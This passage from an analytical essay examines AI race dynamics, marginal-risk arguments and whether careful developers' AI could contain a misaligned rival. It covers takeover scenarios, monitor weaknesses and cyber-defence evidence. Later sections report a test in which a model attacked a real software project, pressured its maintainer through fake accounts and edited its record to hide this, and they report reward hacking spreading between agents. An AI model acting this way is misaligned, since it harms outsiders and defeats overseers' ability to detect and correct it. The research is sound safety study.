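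One company's restraint is therefore more likely to lower the total risk in a race between two developers than in a race among five or six. Rivals also have to believe that the company will hold back, and they have reason to doubt a new pledge to pause because companies have retreated from earlier ones.

A government could be the careful developer. UChicago Harris describes a publicly funded project that puts safety before speed, offers a safer route to the technology and encourages private companies to be more cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that cautious public entry can help "in some environments". A public project adds a competitor, which pushes firms towards speed. To offset that pressure, it has to slow the others or have a good enough chance of beating them. Private firms have little reason to adjust if everybody expects the project to finish last. If ministers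 later tell it to win, it becomes an ordinary competitor with public funding.

Extra resources don't always help either. In the same model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical market size, it also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic when it arrives, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that size it makes a catastrophe more likely. Subsidising computing power for safety-minded companies is therefore more promising where there are few competitors, and Dziuda suggests combining support with limits on the number of competitors.

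### Is a small addition to a large risk acceptable?

A developer might argue that, even if it doesn't make anyone safer, it adds little to a danger that others have already created. The risk that one developer adds, given what the others are doing, is called marginal risk, and it is now part of company policy. As described earlier, OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and Anthropic's policy allows it to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high, partly because its own models add little.

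An extra developer can add little to the total risk. Suppose each developer has an independent 80 per cent chance of building a superintelligence, the first one built decides what happens to everyone, and its developer fails to align it 90 per cent of the time. With two developers, the chance that at least one builds a superintelligence is 96 per cent, so the total risk is 0.96 × 0.90, or 86.4 per cent. A third developer raises the risk by only 2.9 percentage points, to 89.3 per cent, because it affects the total only when neither of the others builds one.

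Dividing the total risk by the number of developers therefore doesn't give each one's contribution. When a catastrophe is very likely anyway, adding or removing one developer hardly changes the total risk. But the size of the change depends on how likely the others are to succeed. If each had a 20 per cent chance of building a superintelligence, the third would add 11.5 points, raising the risk from 32.4 to 43.9 per cent. People who say "someone will build it anyway" are making a claim about that probability, and those who want to build a superintelligence have a reason to estimate it as high.

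All three developers in the example can also make the same calculation. Each finds that it adds 2.9 points of risk and goes ahead. Their marginal risks add up to less than 9 of the 89 points of total risk, and nobody is answerable for the other 80. If they had decided together, they could have avoided all 89 points.

Rules based on marginal risk also have a practical weakness, because each new system becomes part of the background risk for the next. If each company may add one percentage point of risk a month, ten companies may together add ten. A company whose next model would break the limit can release two smaller improvements instead. A limit on total risk would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how to divide the allowed risk among companies.

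People in other dangerous fields don't usually accept the excuse that someone else is already creating the risk. Suppose a virus laboratory has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Over a year, that chance is 11 per cent, and a second, equally risky laboratory raises the total to 21 per cent. No safety inspector would license the second on the grounds that the first was already dangerous. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so if their total risk is large, even a modest share of it can be far more than anyone would tolerate from a single organisation in another industry.

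These objections are convincing against a developer that adds only a little risk, but not against one that lowers the total, since it isn't using other people's recklessness as an excuse for its own. In the superintelligence example, suppose the third developer fails at alignment 50 per cent of the time instead of 90, and all developers that succeed in building superintelligence are equally likely to be first. Adding the third developer then lowers the risk from 86.4 to 76 per cent, and any failure rate below about 81 per cent would also lower it. But this result, like the 22.5 per cent at the beginning, holds only if the first AI prevents all later ones from doing harm.

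### What would happen if the careful people left?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and has a financial stake in it through his wife, doesn't think AI companies are trapped in a race they would all like to leave. He told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that too many of the people involved don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them. He expected Anthropic's rivals to be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious researchers. He expected only "a slight slowing down" even if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies. He would like AI to move more slowly, but thought this slowdown would not make up for losing those people's work on safety.

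His financial interest is a good reason not to rely on his estimate of what rivals would do, though the estimate could still be right. There is now some evidence against it. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called for slowing development in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking Washington to back international work on ways to slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

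A company gives up much less by supporting a slowdown for everyone than by slowing down alone, so these statements don't show that anyone would have followed Anthropic out of the race. They do suggest that several leading companies are in a situation closer to the stag hunt than Karnofsky allowed. He could reply, perhaps rightly, that people listened to Amodei because Anthropic was at the frontier. But being at the frontier also makes Anthropic a rival that others have to keep up with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, an effect that is easy to miss when estimating what would happen if a company withdrew.

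The larger problem is that every entrant can make Karnofsky's argument. Suppose the careless developer's risk is again 40 per cent, and ten careful developers join, each with an independent risk of 5 per cent and no ability to contain anyone. Each can truthfully say that it adds no more than 3 percentage points, but together they raise the total to 64 per cent. Each may also regard some of the other nine as the careless developers it has to keep up with.

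Governments use the argument too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the US Treasury's response to calls for a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objects that such talk gives the technology a "veneer of inevitability" and governments an excuse to do nothing. If nobody tries to restrain the careless developer because everyone assumes it can't be done, the assumption is more likely to come true.

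OpenAI's charter makes the usual case for entry, that the company must be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society. But it also promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and start helping, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. If ten careful entrants all made this promise, they could end up as one large project, which would add much less risk than ten separate ones and might be better able to contain a careless rival. OpenAI's promise depends on it accepting that another project is careful enough to deserve the help.

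## What would it take for careful developers' AI to contain another developer's misaligned AI?

Whether adding a careful developer lowers the total risk depends largely on its chance of containing a careless rival's AI. Containment can mean stopping the rival from deploying a dangerous system, or stopping that system from causing a catastrophe after deployment. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued that the central condition for surviving the arrival of very powerful AI is that cautious actors together have enough power, at every moment, to contain the incautious ones.

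This condition is demanding because it has to hold all the time. Careful developers who stay ahead for five years and then fall behind for three months are exposed during those three months. Karnofsky compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the racers. Cautious actors have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but slowly enough not to cause a catastrophe themselves.

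The condition depends on the combined power of all cautious actors, including governments, so no company has to be strong enough alone. Karnofsky thought these actors would probably need powerful AI of their own, because if they refused to build any, incautious actors would have the stronger systems.

### What defenders could do

A misaligned AI would probably have to break into other people's computers to copy itself or steal resources. Defenders with equally capable AI could find and fix the security holes first. This also works against human criminals, and defenders don't need to know in advance which developer is careless. They also have to protect their own models' weights, because whoever steals them may be far less careful than the company that trained them.

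Defenders also need to notice a dangerous system. Karnofsky suggested that AI projects could agree to let their AI systems check one another for signs of danger, using monitors that pass on only the relevant information. Governments could look for projects that use huge amounts of computing power and disclose nothing about safety. Once an AI is in use, warning signs might include unexplained copies of it or attempts to probe networks unrelated to its job.

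A patient AI might give no such signs. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the best strategy for a misaligned AI may be to stay helpful and honest until people have put it in charge of almost everything. Researchers might find hints of deception inside the model, but he doubted these would convince many people if the AI had never misbehaved.

A rogue AI also needs money, computing power and probably allies. If safe AI systems already do most of the paid work, a rogue one will find it harder to earn money or recruit help. But an AI willing to steal or blackmail could still get money despite this competition. Competition also might not hinder a plan that needs little money, such as ordering materials for a biological weapon.

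Defences against biological attack include screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting new viruses early, making vaccines quickly and cleaning indoor air. Most take much longer to put in place than a software update.

State action is the only one of these measures that can stop a developer who refuses to cooperate. Karnofsky noted that the United States already watches for secret nuclear weapons programmes without asking permission, and might respond to one with threats of sanctions, cyberattacks or even military force. It could treat dangerous AI projects the same way. Governments could also track advanced AI chips and restrict who gets them. This is most promising against a project that needs an enormous data centre, and much less so against an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

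### Does the side with more resources win?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a theoretical reason to expect that defenders with most of the world's resources could keep them. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. If people divide into 99 groups, each with 1 per cent, and each group copies whatever the AI does to gain influence, no group should do worse than the AI, so together the groups keep 99 per cent.

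The premise, which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would gain them similar influence. For example, if the AI makes money by trading shares, people's own AI can make the same trades and put the profits in their account. The influence people gain has to be flexible, because they haven't yet decided what they want in the long run.

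He doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and lists many ways it could fail. The most important is that people may be able to build smart AI but not aligned AI. In that case, they couldn't copy a strategy that depends on being very smart, because the AI they built to carry it out would pursue its own aims.

Several of the other failures arise because people have needs that an AI lacks. A misaligned AI could threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on, although people could threaten the power stations and chip factories it depends on. It could also manipulate the people whose wishes an aligned AI is trying to follow. People also spend most of their resources on living rather than on gaining influence. If the misaligned AI has 1 per cent of all resources and invests everything, while people invest a tenth of theirs, its share of the investment is 1 / (1 + 9.9),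 or about 9 per cent.

Threats are a more serious problem for containment. A minority that doesn't mind if the world is destroyed can demand half of everything in return for sparing it, and the majority can't make the same threat because it does mind. AI systems with simple, explicit goals might also be able to merge their aims and act as a single agent more easily than people can.

On the other hand, a majority can often stop a minority instead of copying it. Karnofsky made this argument less formally in his 2025 interview. He said the good side will probably win if it has 99, 90 or even 70 per cent of the resources, because the side with more resources usually does. Criminals avoid many of the constraints that police work under, yet they rarely bring down a civilisation. He thought a good outcome in such a world was more likely than not, but "not guaranteed".

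He was imagining a world where the three most successful AI companies take moderate precautions, a second group takes fewer, and some irresponsible developers take none. He said the careless developers have to be behind the more careful ones, "because if they're not, then we do have a problem". That is a large assumption, though the leading companies had the highest safety grades in 2026.

The comparison with crime is also limited, because police can succeed while some murders still happen, but containing AI that could kill everyone requires stopping every attempt. Karnofsky accepted that biological weapons might let a side with 1 per cent of the resources destroy the world, but called this a theoretical example because it has never happened. If it had happened, nobody would be alive to observe it, so the historical record is weaker evidence than it looks.

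### Why attack might be easier

An attacker needs only one gap, so a defender has to close them all. If there are 100 possible weaknesses and the defender overlooks each with an independent probability of 1 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one remains open. The same applies to whole fields. Suppose defenders have an independent 95 per cent chance of holding out in each of five areas, such as computer security, biology, persuasion, finance and military force. If a breakthrough in any one of them is enough for a takeover, the chance of preventing a takeover is only 77 per cent.

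Defenders have an advantage when an attacker has to complete several steps. An AI might need to escape from its developer's computers, obtain money, hire people, make a weapon and release it without anyone noticing. If defenders have an even chance of stopping it at each of these five steps, it succeeds only about 3 per cent of the time. Defence in layers works for this reason, provided the layers don't share a flaw. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how few steps an AI needs to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows this for systems that don't exist yet.

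Defenders also have to obey the law. A private security company may protect its clients' servers but usually can't break into somebody else's. Police generally have to wait for a crime, and an AI that gained power purely by persuading people might never break a law. Police can also act only in their own territory. An army or intelligence agency can act abroad, but the other country may treat that as an act of war. But defenders who act legally can use courts, public money and the cooperation of other companies, which a rogue AI could get only by deception.

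If the developer of a misaligned AI recognises the danger, it can ask for help or shut the system down, so the law matters less. A careless developer is more likely to deny that anything is wrong, and may even want its AI to take over. Other companies then have no legal right to interfere, however good their technology is.

Some defences also require dangerous abilities. A defender may need to know how to make a deadly virus to be sure of blocking every way of making one. An AI that hunts down rogue systems around the world must be able to enter and disable other people's computers. An AI with abilities like these would be well placed to cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent if it were misaligned.

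Giving the defender's AI extra powers can raise the total risk of catastrophe even if it improves containment. Suppose the careless developer has a 40 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, and the defender's AI has a 5 per cent risk of causing one itself and a 50 per cent chance of containing the careless developer's AI. Using the formula from the previous section, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 24 per cent. If extra powers raise the chance of containment to 80 per cent but also raise the defender's own risk to 20 per cent, the total rises to 26.4 per cent.

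Some defences avoid this trade-off. seL4's developers proved mathematically that their software, the core of an operating system, was free of whole classes of error, which takes different skills from breaking into it. An air filter can stop a virus even if its maker doesn't know how to design viruses.

### If nobody can build an aligned superintelligence

All of this assumes that the careful developers' AI is itself aligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". On this view, a careful company's superintelligence would also need to be contained.

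MIRI's *The Problem* argues that because training rewards the behaviour developers can observe, it may produce a system that behaves well during training but has other goals. It also argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without human interference, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to disempower people. Developers usually learn from failures, but they might not get the chance after the first serious failure with a superintelligence. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments soon take aggressive action.

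Several superintelligences wouldn't help if they were all misaligned. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) summarises Yudkowsky's expectation that they would make deals with one another, ideally by reading each other's code and adopting a shared goal that gave each as much as it could have won by fighting. It adds that reality would probably be messier, partly because an AI might be able to deceive the others about its code. The defenders might also be fewer than they seem. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, on the book's website, treats any number of AI instances working towards the same end as parts of a single AI. A million copies of one defensive model would share its flaws, so they wouldn't provide independent checks.

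Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers parables and vague theory instead of evidence. They have a stake in the argument, since their critics say their work is helping to destroy the world. Their complaint is a good reason to doubt a figure as high as 90 per cent, but it doesn't show that containment would work, because the case for containment also rests mostly on theory.

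Karnofsky takes a middle position. He agrees that current AI systems aren't aligned, in the sense that developers can't make them behave exactly as intended, but he thinks such systems are far from scheming to take over the world. People aren't perfectly aligned with the common good either, yet most of them do useful, peaceful work. If AI of roughly human ability is similar, even a few months of its work could produce more alignment research than people have ever done. The defenders' AI would then only need to be trustworthy enough to help make the next system safer.

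### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made one of the most detailed arguments that a superintelligence would not easily defeat everyone else. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI secretly infects almost everybody with engineered diseases in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts Buterin's essay with Kokotajlo's replies, and other researchers also commented.

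Buterin's main objection is that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. The same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that in such a world the second-strongest AI should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant testing threefold and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. These are rough guesses, but multiplied together they make an 18-fold reduction. A patient with a disease about as infectious as measles would then infect 0.8 people on average instead of 15, and the disease would die out. But coverage has to be nearly complete. If a fifth of those 15 infections would have happened in places with none of the protections, each patient would still infect 3.7 people.

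He is similarly hopeful about computer security. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would do a lot of damage, but once everybody has one, software companies can find the bugs before they release a program. He also wants people to have their own AI, running on their own devices, to warn them if an extremely persuasive AI tries to manipulate them. If time is short, he thinks it may be enough to protect politicians, officials and others who make the important decisions.

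These defences don't have to guarantee victory, because an AI that already has a comfortable position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing. Buterin says this works only if the hostile AI doesn't control all the local forces responsible for physical security, can't hack everyone's defences at once, and doesn't dominate the information people receive so thoroughly that nobody tries to resist. He considers a single dominant AI dangerous even if its makers mean well, because nobody could respond if it became misaligned.

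He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", which also avoids giving defenders dangerous powers. Kokotajlo replies that armour isn't always practical. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill.

Kokotajlo's larger objection is that there may be no independent second-strongest AI, because by that stage the leading company might have merged with its rivals or driven them out of business. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, adds that the defensive technology would then come from the same misaligned AI systems, which could produce faulty versions. Tom Davidson, another researcher, thinks the company's staff might catch this by asking human experts for their own list of promising defences and checking what the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubts that they would agree on whether an omission was sabotage or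 an ordinary difference of opinion.

Lukas Finnveden and Davidson also disagree about whether misaligned AI systems would cooperate with each other. Finnveden expects several misaligned superintelligences to work together against people and share what they gain. Davidson argues that one of them could do better by betraying the others in return for a reward. He adds that people can back their promises with legal institutions, while an AI that plans to gain power by lying is a poor partner. Finnveden replies that once the systems are far smarter than people, nobody may be able to tell which of them is telling the truth.

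Yudkowsky, who had not read the essay, doubts that people build defences in time. Chatbots sometimes encourage delusions, and he asked why no company had made an AI to talk people out of them before they became a problem. He also noted that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic.

Buterin shows that a quick, clean victory for a misaligned AI is much less certain than the scenario suggests, and Kokotajlo largely concedes this. But Buterin's argument assumes people have at least one strong AI they can trust, so it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who think there won't be one. His argument is most relevant to a world where some developers have aligned their AI and a careless one hasn't, as Karnofsky's condition describes.

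### How large a lead?

Kokotajlo thinks that aligned AI six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would probably lose to it. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of one another, but he expects aligning a superintelligence to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson is less worried about a six-month lag, because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover, or for defence, would take years.

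How much advantage a lead gives depends on how progress accelerates. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If two developers' systems double in capability every six months, one that is six months ahead is always twice as capable. But if growth is faster than exponential, the leader's relative advantage grows. Suppose capability is proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of months left before progress becomes explosive. A developer with 24 months left is 1.25 times as capable as a rival with 30. When the leader has one month left and the rival has seven, the leader is seven times as capable.

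Rapid acceleration therefore makes containment easier if a careful developer is ahead, and perhaps impossible if a careless one is. A careful developer's lead helps only if defences are ready before the careless developer catches up. With a six-month lead, which is within the range of current estimates for open-weight models, a defence that takes two months to build and deploy is ready four months early, while one that takes two years is 18 months late.

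### Four conditions, many times over

Four conditions have to hold for careful developers' AI to contain another developer's misaligned AI.

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The defenders' own AI is aligned, at least well enough to trust with the job | It shares the flaw that made the other AI dangerous, or sabotages the defences |
| The defenders' lead is at least as long as their defences take to deploy | A careless developer gets there first, or the defence involves slow physical work |
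| The defenders detect the threat in time | The AI behaves perfectly until it is too strong to stop, or runs where nobody is looking |
| The defenders have the authority to act | The AI's owner refuses to cooperate, or the AI is in a country that won't help |

The lead matters less for defences that are already in place. Defences that protect everyone automatically, such as air filters, may work without anyone identifying the threat. But where all four conditions are necessary, a weakness in any one can make containment fail. If each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 66 per cent.

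Defenders may also have to succeed repeatedly. Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of containing any one escaped AI, and a single failure leads to catastrophe. If ten AIs escape and the outcomes are independent, the chance of containing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of containing all ten, defenders would need a nearly 99 per cent chance of containing each one.

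The outcomes of the ten escapes may not be independent. If the 10 per cent chance of failure reflects doubt about something that is the same for every escape, such as whether the defenders' AI is aligned, then the defenders will contain either all ten or none, and the chance of containing all ten is still 90 per cent. If each failure is a matter of luck, such as whether somebody notices a warning in time, the chance is closer to 35 per cent.

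Defenders can also learn from each attempt. If each successful containment halves the chance of failure next time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, they have an 81 per cent chance of containing all ten escapes. But careless developers' AI is likely to become more capable in the meantime, so the tenth escape may be harder to contain than the first.

Preventing escapes is often as valuable as getting better at containing them. If defenders have a 90 per cent chance of containing each escape, independently of the others, reducing the number of escapes from ten to three raises the chance of containing them all from 35 to 73 per cent. To reach 73 per cent with ten escapes, defenders would have to cut their failure rate per escape from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent.

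## Do AI-equipped defenders keep up with attackers today?

No developer has yet had to contain a rival's misaligned AI, so the closest evidence comes from cyber security. Attackers and defenders there already use AI, and leading developers have given defenders their stronger models first. By December 2026, AI was finding software flaws much faster than people could repair them, although attackers were using only a small share of those flaws.

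### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld from the public. Anthropic aimed to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June.

By late May the partners had found the 10,000 serious flaws mentioned earlier, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) concluded that progress now depended on how quickly people could check, report and patch them.

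The best public record of the patching covers open-source software, which anyone may use and alter and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97, according to figures from Anthropic's dashboard copied to the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects, and 629 had been patched (Anthropic, 2026). The share patched had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

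The security firm VulnCheck reached a lower figure from Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each finding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, a fix rate of about 4 per cent. The totals almost match the dashboard's, so the two sources differ only in how many flaws they list as fixed. VulnCheck's Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed the same mismatch in late summer, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. He suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and checked it too little. The ledger may also be out of date, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches.

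Many of the unpatched flaws are probably less serious than Claude's ratings suggest. Outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without that check. Garrity found that, among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. If the maintainers would rate the rest the same way, the backlog contains about 2,300 serious flaws rather than 4,500. The number could be even lower if some reports are false. Of the five findings Mythos reported in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, only one was a real vulnerability.

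### Why finding outruns fixing

An AI can search thousands of programs for flaws at once, but people handle most of the later steps. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, judge whether an attacker could reach it, and write a report. The maintainer then has to write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and every user has to install the fix.

Anthropic hired six outside firms to check the possible flaws its models find, but says human review still limits the whole process. By November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached a maintainer. Company security teams and open-source developers, who handle the next step, also tell VulnCheck that they are overwhelmed with reports.

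Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's total rose by about 149 reports a week, while the number of patches rose by about 23 a week. Even if the reports had stopped in November, maintainers patching at that pace would have needed nearly four years to clear the backlog. To stop the backlog growing, they would have had to work six or seven times as fast. Patching slowed slightly, from about 24 patches a week until late August to about 21 a week afterwards. A better bug-finder would not have sped up patching, and if attackers had it too, it would have made matters worse.

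One condition for containment is that the defenders' lead lasts at least as long as their defences take to deploy, and in this case it did not. In late August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, giving everyone a model that could build complete attacks. By then, maintainers had patched 421 of the flaws Anthropic's models had found in open-source software, but more than 20,000 possible flaws had not yet reached a maintainer. GLM-5.3 would not necessarily find the same flaws, and many may be harmless, but a head start of four to five months was too short to deal with them all.

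A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing it reveals that the software had a flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model could use published patches to exploit flaws before users had received the update. A patch helps people whose software updates automatically within hours, but people who wait weeks may be in more danger than before it came out. Keeping patches secret wouldn't help for long, because attackers with good models can look for the flaws themselves.

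### Where defence is going better

Large companies can patch far faster than volunteers. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. That month's total is over twice what the dashboard shows for all the open-source projects since the programme began. Microsoft has paid engineers and a system for sending customers updates, so the open-source backlog seems to come from a shortage of staff and money as much as from a limit on what defenders can do. However, a record number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws remain.

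Mathematical proofs like the one for seL4, the operating-system core mentioned earlier, are becoming much easier to produce. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after patching bugs it found. Attackers can't break a proved property by improving their AI, so proof is the most promising defence against an AI cleverer than the defenders.

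But a proof covers only the specific claim proved. One such proof shows that no input up to a set size can make single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips crash with a memory error. It doesn't cover larger inputs, other kinds of fault, or a user who gives away a password.

Attackers also ignore most flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, so defenders who can guess which flaws matter have a manageable job. But because the total more than doubled, the number exploited did too, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 so far in 2026. Attackers may yet exploit others recorded this year.

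On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So the defences mostly exist, but the victims had not put them in place. As with the unpatched software, stronger AI for defenders doesn't fix this weakness unless the AI can also install the defences.

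### Is the defenders' own AI dependable?

Giving AI more of the work would relieve the shortage of people, provided the AI does what the defenders want. A routine test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 gave a reason to doubt that it will. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which seven models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI let them use the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

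AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations outside the test, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody questioned the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

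The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But the behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual network traffic. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. Once alerted, staff stopped every run within about an hour.

The conditions were unusually permissive. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. These conditions don't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in runs where the agent had everything it needed. Mythos 5, the model that attacked a software project, is the one Anthropic supplies to protect software. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers it only through Project Glasswing and without the safety classifiers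 of its public version, Fable 5.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode at AISI with every outside system simulated. They restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its own earlier work and added up to 16 statements to the summary making clear that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although it usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. With an added section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

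They then put eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios, to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models look much better, and a developer that finds a fault like this can presumably train some of it away. However, those models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. When Mythos 5 did stop, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm, which suggests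 it would have gone further in an easier setting.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding, on poor evidence, that its target was part of the simulation. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept such a conclusion, and Anthropic thinks its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason. Even complete records don't guarantee quick detection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the internet during tests and they entered real outside systems. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic, a careful developer, didn't come across the transcripts until August. It would have much less information about what a rival's model had done.

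### When one agent cheats

Defending a large part of the world's software would take many AI agents working together, and agents can learn bad behavior from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified.

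When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still copied it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30 per cent of agents were cheating if honest agents stayed silent, and 12 per cent if honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked best when they came early. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20 per cent cheated after a warning if the cheat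 had not yet been labelled in the record, but 82 per cent did if it had been recorded as accepted.

This copying weakens the case for using several agents to check each other. If three agents work on the same repair in turn, and each has an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating, all three cheat about once in 3,000 repairs. If the first agent has the same 7 per cent chance, but its cheat is accepted and the next two each copy it 94 per cent of the time, all three cheat about once in 16 repairs. A cheat might be a patch that passes its tests without fixing the flaw, and the defenders' records would then list the flaw as fixed.

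The results depend a good deal on the model. About four-fifths of Vaid's agents were copies of one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The task matters too, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem that Vaid gave the networks. AISI found that every model it analysed in its cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models showed no clear tendency to cheat more or less often. It thinks that how developers train a model matters more than how capable the model is. If so, a careful developer can make its agents more dependable, but it can't assume that they already are.

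### From hackers to a misaligned AI

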